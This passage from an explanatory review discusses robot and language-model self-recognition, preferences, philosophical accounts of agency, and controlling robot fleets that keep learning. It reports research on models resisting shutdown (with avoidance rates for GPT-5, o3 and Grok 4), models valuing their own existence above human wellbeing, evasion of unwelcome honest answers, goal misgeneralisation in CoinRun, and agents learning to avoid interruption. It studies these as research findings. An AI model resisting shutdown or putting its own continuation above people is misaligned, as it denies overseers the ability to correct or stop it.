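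In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) criticize training a model to predict the next word or pixel, because the model then uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter for planning. They propose building robots around a model that predicts the results of actions, similar to the forward models described earlier but larger.

### A robot that worked out what it was

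*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could tell from sensor data what kind of body it was in. The researchers connected Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepts images as well as text, to a wheeled robot about the size of a coffee table. In each round the model received a camera image, the robot's position, speed and acceleration, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. It then had to state what kind of thing it was, its size, how it moved and what surrounded it. A summary of its earlier answers served as its memory in the next round.

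The researchers kept most robotics terms out of the instructions, writing "sources of information" instead of "sensors", for example. In the first round the model described itself as a "static sensing unit". It soon began describing itself as a mobile indoor robot that avoids obstacles, and it did so for most of the 657 rounds. A second copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers from 0 to 5. The answers about what kind of thing it was averaged 3.27, and a 5 would have required the robot's exact make.

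The researchers then removed one source of information at a time. Without the camera, the average grade for identity fell to 1.66, and the model usually identified itself as an inspection drone hovering in place. Without the memory, grades jumped between 0 and 5 from one round to the next, especially for movement, because a single snapshot contains little evidence of how something moves. Removing any other sensor made little difference because the remaining ones supplied much the same information.

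#### Inference or recitation?

A sceptic could say that the model was reciting what people write about robots. Few things other than robots report their acceleration and their distance from obstacles as lists of numbers, and the instructions gave "a robot, a car or a human being" as examples of possible answers. The estimates of size also look more like a typical small robot than this one:

| | Model's average estimate | Actual size |
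|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 cm | 54 cm |
| Width | 34 cm | 58 cm |
| Height | 34 cm | 23 cm |

The grader still gave these estimates an average of 3.14 out of 5 because it scored them on plausibility for a mobile robot, not accuracy.

The model's answer changed when it lost the camera data, so recitation can't be the whole explanation. But "inspection drone" is another stock description. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note that the model starts with vast knowledge of the world. They use this to explain a statistical result in which the model's account of how it moved depended on its idea of what it was, rather than the reverse.

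A stronger test would attach the same sensors to something that isn't a robot, such as a shopping trolley pushed by a person, and leave the word "robot" out of the instructions. If the model still described an autonomous robot, the sceptic would be right. The researchers used only one robot and left other bodies to future work.

A more basic limit is that the language model didn't drive. Separate mapping software chose the route while the model commented on the data. Unlike TIAGo in front of the mirror, Gemini had no movements of its own to compare with what it sensed, so the experiment couldn't test the second of Butz and colleagues' questions, "did I do it?"

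Language models can also produce first-person reports that have little to do with the robot's state. Futurism's *Robot Meltdown* describes a model in the Butter-Bench project that was asked to dock its vacuum cleaner. The model generated a statement that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos", followed by a quotation from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

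The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad takes a stricter view in the blog post *“Body Awareness”?*. He accepts that a robot can connect some of its words to things by sensing and handling them, but considers this trivial on a small scale. He thinks it would make sense to talk of body awareness only in a robot whose physical abilities matched a person's, and that nobody can build such a robot by adding sensors to an existing language model.

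#### A fact that no text contains

One way to make sure a model isn't reciting its training text is to ask about something that varies from body to body, since the text can't contain the answer. Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR on the Wall*, gave vision-language models a simulated body whose colour they couldn't see directly. The room contained an unlabelled mirror and several coloured cubes. The model chose its own movements and had to go to the cube that matched its body's colour.

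Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90.5% of trials, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71.4%, and Ministral 3 14B, a smaller model, in 9.5%. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in every trial but chose correctly in only 57.1%, so finding the mirror wasn't the main difficulty.

The stronger models can therefore learn a new fact about their body and act on it, but their statements about themselves during the trials are much less reliable. In 61.9% of its trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a body colour before the mirror came into view. Someone who read only its statements would have credited it with self-knowledge it didn't yet have.

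Because the mirror showed only one body, a model could also succeed at the task by assuming that the body was its own, which it could have learned to do from text about mirrors. That assumption does not help when two identical robots are in view, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-5.5 did little better than guessing.

### Preferences in models without bodies

Researchers have studied preferences mostly in language models that have no body at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and made them choose A or B. They asked each question in both orders, much as Pfefferle and colleagues had switched the macaques' bottles, and fitted the answers to a formula:

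P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Here μ is the average value the model seems to put on an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average values of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

If a model's answers fit this formula well, its choices follow a consistent ranking. A simpler check is to look for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a painting, and a painting to a parrot. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop value systems as they grow, including some values their developers wouldn't want, such as valuing their own existence above human wellbeing.

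#### Does the wording create the preference?

The most direct criticism concerns the forced choice. One reported result was that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared 11 countries on two versions of a rating scale. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale.

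The ranking therefore depended on the format, but the neutral answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Developers train models to avoid offensive comparisons, so "no preference" could be a polite answer that models learned to give even when they have a weak tendency to favor one option.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate strong preferences from weak ones. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, such as truthfulness or privacy, and then had them choose between actions in invented dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal" to the first kind of question, they did so at least 48% of the time. The preferences they still expressed predicted their forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the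 dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

Wording can also affect a model's choice regardless of what the options are. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared 50 ways of asking for a preference and found that some made models more likely to pick whichever option came first. A wording that did this for names usually did it for cities too. Asking in both orders cancels this bias on average, but it can't reveal a preference too weak to overcome the bias.

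#### Choices with consequences

When a model only states which outcome it prefers, its answer has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models were generally more likely to choose the short version of a tedious task than of a creative task requiring the same amount of text, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

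The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They almost always preferred questions that led to the kind of abstract reflection they write when they can write about anything. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't obviously explain such preferences, because customers want AI to do their tedious work. But the researchers couldn't test versions of the models from before that training. The dislike of tedium might come from the text the models first learned from, since people complain about alphabetising far more than they praise it.

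Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found an important limit. They first measured the preferences of seven models, and the resulting rankings predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer compared the results:

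| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a special effort or none | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |

The models did better work when told to, but not when offered a reward they had ranked highly. A language model can rank rewards consistently without the ranking influencing anything else it does. By contrast, Darwin VII's liking for certain tastes determined what it learned to approach.

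#### One sentence can reverse them

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied what drives two models' choices between tasks. In both models they found a direction in the network's activity, which they call a preference vector, that predicted which tasks the model would choose. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B, they added the vector to the activity on the words describing one task and subtracted it from the activity on the words describing the other. Depending on which task they added it to, the model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time. This gave them far more control than researchers had over the maze agent.

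The model's preferences depended on the character it was playing. By default, harmless tasks scored higher on the vector than harmful ones, but the order reversed when the instructions gave the model an evil persona. An instruction as simple as "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese. Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas.

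It is hard to judge how durable a language model's preferences are. The light-seeking agent kept its preference for dozens of trials, and no instruction could have removed it. An instruction can reverse a language model's preference within one conversation, but it doesn't alter the network, so the default returns in the next. An operator could therefore easily override an unwanted preference, but would have to retrain the model to remove it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the values of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions.

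None of these experiments used a robot. It is unknown whether a model that chooses to sort the shorter list of words would also end a robot's more tedious chores early.

### Shutdown without a bodily need

In tests, language models controlling robots have sometimes resisted being switched off. A homeostatic agent might do so because it expects relief from hunger, but a language model has no hunger. Akila Kadambi, a researcher at UCLA, says in a UCLA Health article that a human body registers when it is depleted or in danger, and that current AI systems have no equivalent.

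Two other explanations fit better. Training rewards models for finishing tasks, and a model can't finish if it is switched off, so this reward could act like the survival bonus for a homeostatic agent. Alternatively, the instructions may not have made clear that the model should stop even if its task was incomplete.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses tests by Schlatter and colleagues that bear on whether unclear instructions explain why some language models avoid shutdown. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Unclear instructions could therefore explain much of the avoidance by GPT-5 and o3, while Grok 4's needs some further explanation, such as a strong tendency to finish the task. Neither explanation requires the models to have learned a need through a body. Most of the results for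 the twelve other models are, if anything, evidence against shutdown avoidance being widespread.

### What still requires a body

The case for needing a body is weaker for preferences than for attachments or a model of oneself. Language models make choices that are far from random, and their developers did not intend all of them. In the stronger cases, the choices stay the same when the order and format of the options change. These choices count as preferences under the definition used here, though only within a given persona. An agent can therefore have preferences without having a body of its own. But language models learned from text written by people who get tired, hungry and bored, so we can't conclude from them that preferences would arise if nobody had ever had a body.

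Whether a self-model needs data from the body depends on what it has to predict. A language model can learn from text what robots are generally like, and this was enough for Gemini to describe itself as one. It needs data from its own body to learn specific facts, such as that the body is green or 54 centimetres long, although the mirror experiment suggests that a strong model can use such data without earlier practice in that body. Predicting how the body will move is harder, and even Gemini Robotics 2 needs examples from each new body to control it.

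Attachment is the only one of the three that none of these studies tested. As defined here, it involves staying near someone, which a chatbot can't do because it has no physical location. A robot run by a language model could, and a written memory like the one Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used might let it recognise the same person from week to week. An experimenter would then have to check whether the robot sought that person out when its instructions gave it no reason to, and whether it still did so after someone deleted the memory.

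## Whether a learned preference or self is the agent's own

Behavioural tests can show that a robot has a lasting preference that it learned from experience, but not whether anything matters to the robot. In Yoshida and Man's food game, the agent with the food eats because a fall in its energy raises its drive. A sceptic can accept every result of that experiment and still say that only the researchers cared whether the agent ate.

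Philosophers, neuroscientists and roboticists disagree about what would prove the sceptic wrong. They differ over whether a simulated need counts as a need, and whether it matters that people chose the agent's drives, given that evolution fixed human hunger and fear without anyone's consent.

### Bodies that have to keep rebuilding themselves

A living cell, unlike a stone, has to keep taking in material and rebuilding itself to continue existing. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that this gives an organism a stake in what happens to it. Food is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone has assigned them a value. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a cell's continuous self-production autopoiesis. A car factory doesn't have it, because it makes cars and not itself.

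Enactivists build on this idea and hold that things can matter only to a system that must keep producing itself. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who helped to create the light-seeking agent, argues that the system must also detect when it is drifting towards its limits and act in time, which he calls adaptivity. A bacterium has it if it swims towards sugar before it starves. Self-production alone separates only life from death, since a cell either holds together or doesn't, so things can't go better or worse for a cell without adaptivity.

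A simulated need fails this test. When energy falls too low in the food game, the program ends the episode and the computer is unharmed. A real battery hardly does better, because a robot with a flat battery will work again if someone charges it a year later, whereas a starved animal cannot be revived. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar contrast between organisms, which produce themselves through their bodies, and AI systems that use a body mainly as an interface for carrying out ready-made policies.

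Enactivists hold that an organism's needs can be its own even if evolution shaped them. On their view, food is good for a bacterium because of what the bacterium is doing now to stay alive, not because of how its ancestors came by their appetites. By the same reasoning, a cell that a chemist designed from scratch would have needs of its own.

Animals do many things that don't help them stay alive. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, gives the example of the male funnel-web spider, which can spend decades in its den ambushing prey. To mate, it has to leave the den and face an uncertain world, because no female will come to it. If staying alive were the only source of value, mating would have no value for the spider.

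Godfrey-Smith uses the example against a different theory, but enactivists need to answer it too. Di Paolo answers that habits and ways of life also need upkeep, so an agent can have a stake in them even when they don't benefit its body. This makes it harder to rule out robots having a stake in their habits. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot had no metabolism, but its habits lasted only because it kept performing them. Froese and Ziemke's stricter standard would still exclude it.

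### Feeling and a body at risk

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio starts from feelings, which he regards as the mental side of the body's efforts to regulate itself. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) summarises his account of a "core self", in which the sense of owning a body and acting through it rests on processes that ensure survival. In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man, who later worked on the food game, asked who an AI system's goals belong to. They proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials with sensors throughout, so that the machine would have a body to look after. They thought regulating such a body might give a robot an equivalent of feeling.

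Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, asks for more than a vulnerable body. Biological naturalism, as he uses the term, is the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His argument runs from the mind down to the cell:

1. The brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions when they are wrong.
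2. It treats signals from inside the body in the same way, but there the main purpose is control. The prediction works as a target. The brain predicts a normal temperature, for example, and the body acts until the prediction comes true. Emotions feel good or bad because they belong to this kind of control.
3. Regulation doesn't stop at the brain. Each neuron has to keep itself alive, and some of its signals may serve to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. It is therefore hard to separate what a neuron computes from what keeps it going.
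4. The free energy principle, a mathematical theory of systems that resist falling apart, suggests that metabolism and perception minimise the same kind of quantity.

Seth concludes that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. He accepts that a robot could have real homeostasis, since it needs energy and an intact structure, but says it would still not produce itself. Damasio and Man's soft robot could therefore meet their condition but not his. Enactivists also require self-production, but they require it for anything to matter to an agent at all, whereas Seth requires life for consciousness. On all these views, who set the body's targets makes no difference, as long as the body regulates itself now.

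On simulated needs, Seth points out that "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." Simulating something is certain to produce it only if computation alone is enough to produce it. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the common reply that a simulated calculator really does add.

A preference, as defined here, consists in how an agent chooses, so a simulated agent that chooses in the right way has one. Addition is similar, since a simulation that adds numbers is really adding. Seth allows much the same for intelligence, which he says is broadly about doing. Hunger as a feeling may be more like rain, which doesn't make anything wet when it is simulated. A simulated agent's preference for food could then be real even if its hunger isn't.

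#### Replies to Seth

Godfrey-Smith agrees that consciousness may depend on biology but rejects prediction as its basis. If the purpose of action were to make sensations predictable, a spider would do best to stay in its den. Corals are an even stronger counterexample, because they release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once and never find out whether the timing was good.

Seth had answered an earlier form of this objection by saying that living things must let some things change so that others stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping things the same. If he is right, consciousness may still require life, but Seth's argument fails at the step from perception to action. The objection also counts against the idea that prediction alone could give a robot a motive, an idea that TIAGo's unprogrammed imitation seemed to support. *Steam-engine naturalism*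 also criticizes Seth's use of these theories.

Kleiner points out in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that engineers already use predictive processing in AI systems, and that they build chips that work in continuous time and robots with bodies. If biological naturalists base consciousness on any of these properties, they will have to call a suitably designed machine conscious. If they switch each time to a property that machines still lack, their account depends only on what engineers have not yet built.

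Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what conscious organisms have in common. This would exclude machines insofar as engineers need such a description to build them. But it would also leave unspecified which feature of life matters, and *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* criticises biological naturalists for already being unclear about this. *Diverse Intelligence* doubts that anyone can set convincing limits, partly because researchers now make hybrids of evolved and engineered material. Seth's position is somewhat flexible here, since he doesn't insist on carbon and leaves open what counts as alive.

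### A self in parts

Prescott and colleagues treat the self as a whole made up of subsystems, rather than looking for a single property that makes something a self. The main subsystems provide the sense of owning a body, of causing one's own actions and of lasting through time. On their account, these depend on networks of predictive models, which engineers can build and test separately. The robots that learned to recognise their own bodies had pieces of the first two senses. Other parts of the self, such as a life story, develop later in children and could come later in robots.

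Prescott and colleagues also note that many robots sense the positions of their joints, but few sense their own internal condition. Robots don't breathe or digest, so they have much less internal activity to sense. Few have a full artificial skin, and existing skins detect contact without registering it as pleasant or painful. The researchers expect self-healing materials and more animal-like power sources to make robots more aware of their internal state.

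For someone who builds an agent's self from bodily experience, a simulated need is a useful component but a poor substitute for a real internal state. The origin of the drives matters little, because although evolution supplies an infant's first components and engineers supply a robot's, both then develop a self through experience.

#### A point of view shaped by a body

In *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (2026), Pae tried to build one of the missing parts, a point of view that depends on the state of the body. The agents in Pae's two earlier models had no body to regulate. In the first, *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026), a slowly changing internal state carried traces of the agent's history and influenced its actions. In the second, *Same World, Differently Given* (2026), that state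 also altered how the agent took in the same input.

The new agent moves on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Its observations get clearer towards the right. A variable u, which stands for the health of its body, tends to rise near the top and fall near the bottom:

next u = 0.995u − 0.002 − 0.001 (if the agent moved) + 0.05A

A runs from about 0.5 in the top row to −0.5 in the bottom row. When u is near zero, an agent standing still gains about 0.023 per step at the top and loses about 0.027 at the bottom. The agent receives only a compressed version of u, plus noisy hints about the neighbouring squares.

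One part of the network learns to predict how each action would change u. Errors in predicting the body feed into the slow internal state, which Pae calls the agent's perspective. A separate "conative" link trains the policy to favour actions expected to raise u. Pae trained 30 complete agents, 30 without the conative link, and 30 in which errors in predicting the body could not reach the perspective. In a later test, Pae lowered u for 20 steps, then measured how much each agent's perspective differed from that of an undisturbed copy.

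| Agents | Time in the top right | Time at the bottom | Shift in perspective after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.0% | 2.2% | 0.25 |
| No conative link | 38.4% | 14.6% | 0.19 |
| No route from body to perspective | 70.1% | 2.2% | 0.04 |

All three groups learned which direction was better for the body, but the agents without the conative link made little use of this knowledge. An agent that stayed on the right for the clearer view and ignored the vertical direction would have spent about a third of its time in the top right anyway. Like the work on body-modelling robots, this suggests that an agent can know what is good for its body without being moved to pursue it.

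The complete agents and those in the bottom row of the table behaved almost identically, although only the complete agents' perspective kept a lasting trace of a bodily shock. Pae does not claim that any of them is conscious. Pae also denies that the body predictions are a stand-in for reward, since an agent can learn them without acting on them. That is fair, but the conative link works much like a reward. The agents seek a higher u because Pae wrote a rule that trains them to. Enactivists and Seth would also say that the agents have no body, because u is a number in a program.

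### Purposes at one remove

Deflationists say that a machine's purposes belong to the people who made it, and that learning is only a less direct way for those people to get what they want. On this view, Darwin VII's learned liking for stripes is its builders' instruction in another form. A real need, such as keeping a battery charged, doesn't make a robot's purposes its own any more than a simulated need does, because engineers decide to fit the battery and choose the charge level that the robot maintains. Deflationists can say that human drives are different because evolution has no purposes to pass on.

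The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked that contrast in the 1980s with a story about a person who wants to survive for centuries in a hibernation capsule. The person builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Nobody can foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to make its own plans. Genes produced human bodies in much the same way, as machines that help genes survive. If the robot's purposes are only the sleeper's, as a deflationist would say, then human purposes would belong only to human genes.

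A deflationist can reply that engineers intend a robot to have its drives, while genes don't literally intend anything. That difference doesn't seem to settle whose drive it is. If parents selected an embryo because it would have a large appetite, the child's hunger would still be the child's own. Lack of consent can't show that the drive isn't the robot's own either, since nobody consents to the drives they start with.

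The CoinRun agent is a more direct problem for the deflationary view. Its trainers wanted it to collect the coin, but it learned to run past it, so it did not acquire their purpose. It also steers around obstacles to reach a goal they didn't intend, which a clock that runs fast does not do, so the deflationist will find it harder to dismiss the behavior as a similar malfunction.

### When a learner has goals

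In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks when a learning system becomes an agent with goals. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour counts as action only if learning has linked it to an internal state because of what that state indicates. For example, a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty learns to connect the sight of them with eating, so eating them becomes an action.

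Butlin objects that this is too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity indicated a panda, but it wasn't trying to achieve anything. He therefore requires the learning process to take account of how one output affects the next input, and to promote some kind of feedback over a series of steps. AlexNet's answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. The block robot's Q-learning meets both conditions.

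This has some odd consequences. Because agency depends on a system's history, an agent keeps its goals after engineers stop its learning, so the virtual chicks and fish would still be agents after training. But a second system trained to copy an agent's behaviour exactly would not be an agent. Neither would a robot that learned only from demonstrations, or a language model that has learned only to predict the next word.

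For Butlin, a simulated need is enough, and so is the score in an Atari game. *An Eye for an 'I'* (Miller, 2025) argues that agency does require a sense of embodiment, but allows for a limited form of it in a limited world such as a simple game. Butlin also doesn't think it matters that people designed the system, because a history of learning can give a whole system a standard of success, much as natural selection gives a heart its function.

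Dennett asked why learning should have this special role when evolution or design could produce the same link between a state and a behaviour. Butlin accepts Dretske's view that learning has this role, but doesn't fully defend it. His partial answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The light-seeking agent probably didn't gain a new goal in Butlin's sense when it switched from one light to the other, because the rule that changed its connections had no measure of success over a trial.

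Whether the CoinRun agent achieves its own goal when it runs past the coin depends on what makes a goal its own. It fails if training sets the goal, but succeeds if the goal is whatever it reliably steers towards. Tan defends a third option, that to desire something is to represent it as a reward, and argues that this allows for desires in a learner with a policy and a critic. But the CoinRun agent's critic assigned a high value to the wall, while its policy moved the agent past it. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, holds that an AI system needs some unity of purpose to count as an agent, and a system whose policy and critic conflict this much might lack it.

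### Wants as physical things

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks accounts like these leave out what a want is made of. In *Machine wanting* (2013), he argues that wants are physical things or events, not propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in one, and a machine that only reasons would never want anything. In goal-directed systems, he says, something small moves inside a larger field that steers it. A bacterium swimming up a food gradient often drifts off course, but the gradient surrounds it and can always guide it back.

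In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) propose that human wants, such as the desire to post a letter, are fields of activity in the brain that surround and outlast the mechanisms for thinking and moving. In their example, someone walking to the post office with a letter stops to chat with a neighbour and leaves the pavement to escape a dog, but still ends up at the post office. They call the proposal speculative and say it has no positive support yet.

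In 2013 McShea allowed that one thing could contain another virtually, in software, so a simulated want is possible in principle. He suspected, though, that physical containment works better and might need new hardware. The closest candidates here for a simulated want are the light-seeker, whose slowly changing connections guide its fast activity, and Pae's agent, with its slow perspective. McShea and Babcock insist that containment in the brain would have to be literal.

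Their theory also weakens the deflationary argument. A guiding field is always outside the thing it guides, even when both are inside the same animal, so outside guidance can't show that a goal isn't real. But the theory implies that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed too, with one level of structure where a dung beetle has many. Robots would fall somewhere on this scale, but the theory doesn't establish where on it a want begins to matter to whatever has it.

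### Who could be wronged

Taking away a robot's charger may wrong its owner. It wrongs the robot only if something matters for the robot's own sake. Many philosophers think that this takes feeling, while others think that desires or goals could be enough. Most of the positions above are theories of mind and not of morality, but they have moral consequences:

| What makes a preference or self the agent's own | Could frustrating a learned preference wrong the agent? | Would a self-model without feeling count? |
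|---|---|---|
| Self-production | Only if the agent must keep producing itself | No, because a model alone has no stake in anything |
| A vulnerable body | Possibly, if the preference helps to regulate that body | No |
| Life | Only if the agent is alive and also conscious | No |
| The right parts | Perhaps, if some parts make things feel good or bad | It would be part of a self, with uncertain moral weight |
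| Nothing, since its purposes are the designers' | No | No |
| Goals from learning | Only if goals matter without feeling | Only as a means to the agent's goals |
| A physical field | Perhaps to some degree | No, because a model is not a want |

Having a stake or a goal can hardly be enough on its own to make an agent matter morally. A bacterium produces itself and acts to stay alive, but few people think that an antibiotic wrongs it. An Atari-playing program has goals in Butlin's sense, but it isn't obviously worse off for losing a game. If it were, each of its many failed attempts in training would be a small wrong. Anyone who thinks that goals matter even in an agent that feels nothing therefore needs a stricter condition, and Shea's unity of purpose could be part of it.

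For those who require feeling, the difficult cases are robots whose bodies deteriorate when their needs go unmet. Damasio and Man would have little reason to worry about a Nao that accepts comfort from only one person and keeps searching for that person after it is sold. Its arousal is only a number in a program, and its body does not get worse when the number rises. A soft robot that had learned to seek out the person who repairs its rips would be harder to dismiss, because separating them would leave its body damaged. Seth would still want to know whether the robot was alive. He also warns, in the abstract in Behavioral and Brain Sciences' *Call for Commentary Proposals*, that people who credit machines with minds too readily end up underestimating themselves.

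A self-model alone adds little to the case that a preference or self is the agent's own. The Cornell robot modeled its shortened leg, but that did not make a short leg bad for it. A shock to the body changed some of Pae's agents internally and left others nearly unchanged, although the two groups had behaved alike in training. If an internal difference like this ever amounted to feeling, people might not be able to detect it by watching the agent.

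## Controlling robots that keep learning

People have to live and work with a robot's preferences, whether or not those preferences are its own. Controllability is how reliably people can direct a robot, correct what it has learned and switch it off. It is hardest to judge in a robot that is still learning, because its behavior may have changed since it was last tested.

### Fleets that learn on the job

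As *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) explains, robots that keep learning after deployment usually work using their current policy, which training replaces from time to time. In 2026 several developers trained whole fleets this way. *SOP* (2026) connected a fleet to one central learner, which updated a shared vision-language-action model using the experience of all the robots.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, built on that system with 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot. The robots restocked shelves, packed shoes, and made tea, juice and cocktails. They kept learning for four hours as they worked, for a combined total of about 60 hours of experience. The central learner sent them a new policy after every 50 training steps. Their average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. During those hours, the researchers trained only the part of the network that generates movements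 and froze the part that handles images and language, to preserve what it had already learned.

The largest of these experiments is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), with up to 96 AgiBot robots. People first taught the robots with demonstrations and corrections. After that, the robots supplied all the actions they learned from, and people only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The learning worked like this:

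1. Every successful attempt goes into a shared store of examples.
2. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of it, stopping a third of a second before the end, and looks for similar stretches in the successful attempts.
3. Training then uses the best matches more often, so the policy practises what worked in situations like the one that went wrong. It never imitates the failed attempt.
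4. The updated policy goes back to all the robots.

In one multi-stage task, the robots had to put a phone, a charger and three other items in their places in a box and close it. Learning with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had not contributed to the training. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in a single day.

Each virtual chick had its own network, so its companions shaped only that chick's preferences. The 96 robots pool what they learn in one policy, so a habit that starts with a few of them can spread to the rest. If the policy came to favour one operator, every robot would favour that operator, including robots that had never met them. A robot could form an attachment of its own only if some of what it learned was not shared.

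Switching off one of these robots does almost nothing to the policy, which runs on remote servers. The other robots keep working, and the one that stopped gets the current version when it restarts. To remove a habit from the fleet, an operator would have to restore an earlier version of the policy. They would also have to delete the attempts that led to the habit from the shared store, or training could bring it back.

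A robot can also keep learning when nobody changes its model's weights. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, describes a system called SimplEvo in which the language model GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly. The model wrote notes for itself after each practice attempt, and its success rate on a set of robot tasks rose from 46.7% to 81.7% while its weights stayed the same. A robot's behaviour may therefore keep changing even if its developer says the model is frozen.

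### Freezing or updating

Freezing a robot completely means that people use exactly what the developers tested, but the robot also keeps any unwanted preferences. A frozen CoinRun agent will keep running past the coin, and the virtual chicks could not form new attachments after their sensitive period ended.

Freezing only the model creates a further difficulty for robots that call a language model over the internet. Dong and colleagues point out that the developers of these robots cannot retrain the model to make it safer. The developers can change only the surrounding software, such as the robot's memory and tools, which a self-improving robot keeps rewriting.

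Continued learning can repair faults, and the 96-robot experiment is good evidence of this. Across its five tasks, the average failure rate fell from 19% to 2.7% without any new demonstrations. But the same experiment also shows how easily more learning can make a robot worse. These are the results for packing the phone:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before the fleet began learning from its own attempts | 79.2% |
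| 96 robots | 98.3% |
| 16 robots | 86.7% |
| 16 robots, new policy every 100 training steps instead of every 500 | 75.0% |
| 16 robots, without the search for similar successes | 64.2% |

With only eight robots, the success rate also ended lower than it started. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. In these cases, the developers would have done better to freeze the policy at the start.

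An obvious safeguard is to test every new version and keep it only if it is no worse than the last. A survey by Dong and colleagues compares 18 systems that retrain a robot's policy, and only two of them make a new version pass a test. In ten of the 18, people decide what the robot practises and what counts as success, while in the other eight a general-purpose model makes some of those decisions. The survey also describes *Scale and Selection*, an experiment on changes to a robot's software tools. Keeping a change only when it beat the current version improved success on new cases, but accepting every change did not.

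Testing is slow compared with training. The 96-robot experiment used 120 trials to evaluate a policy. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so one evaluation needs four to six hours of robot time, while the whole day's training took less than eight hours. Nobody could test every version that thoroughly before sending it out. Even then, if a policy does something dangerous in one attempt out of 200, there is a 55% chance that 120 trials will miss it.

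A success rate also doesn't reveal preferences that don't affect success. A shop robot that had developed a habit of restocking one brand first would score as well as one that had not. To find such a preference, the developers would have to give the robot choices and swap the options around, as researchers do with animals.

Developers can also freeze some parts of a robot and let others learn. Wang and colleagues froze the part of the network that handles images and language, and the Munich group's adapters protect old skills in a similar way. ENPIRE, which the survey also covers, keeps its safety limits fixed during training and counts every breach as a failure. Fixing the safety limits is probably the most useful of these approaches, because developers don't need to know in advance what the robot will learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety.

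### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

When people supervise a robot that is still learning, their interventions become part of its experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A trip outside therefore earns the robot only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

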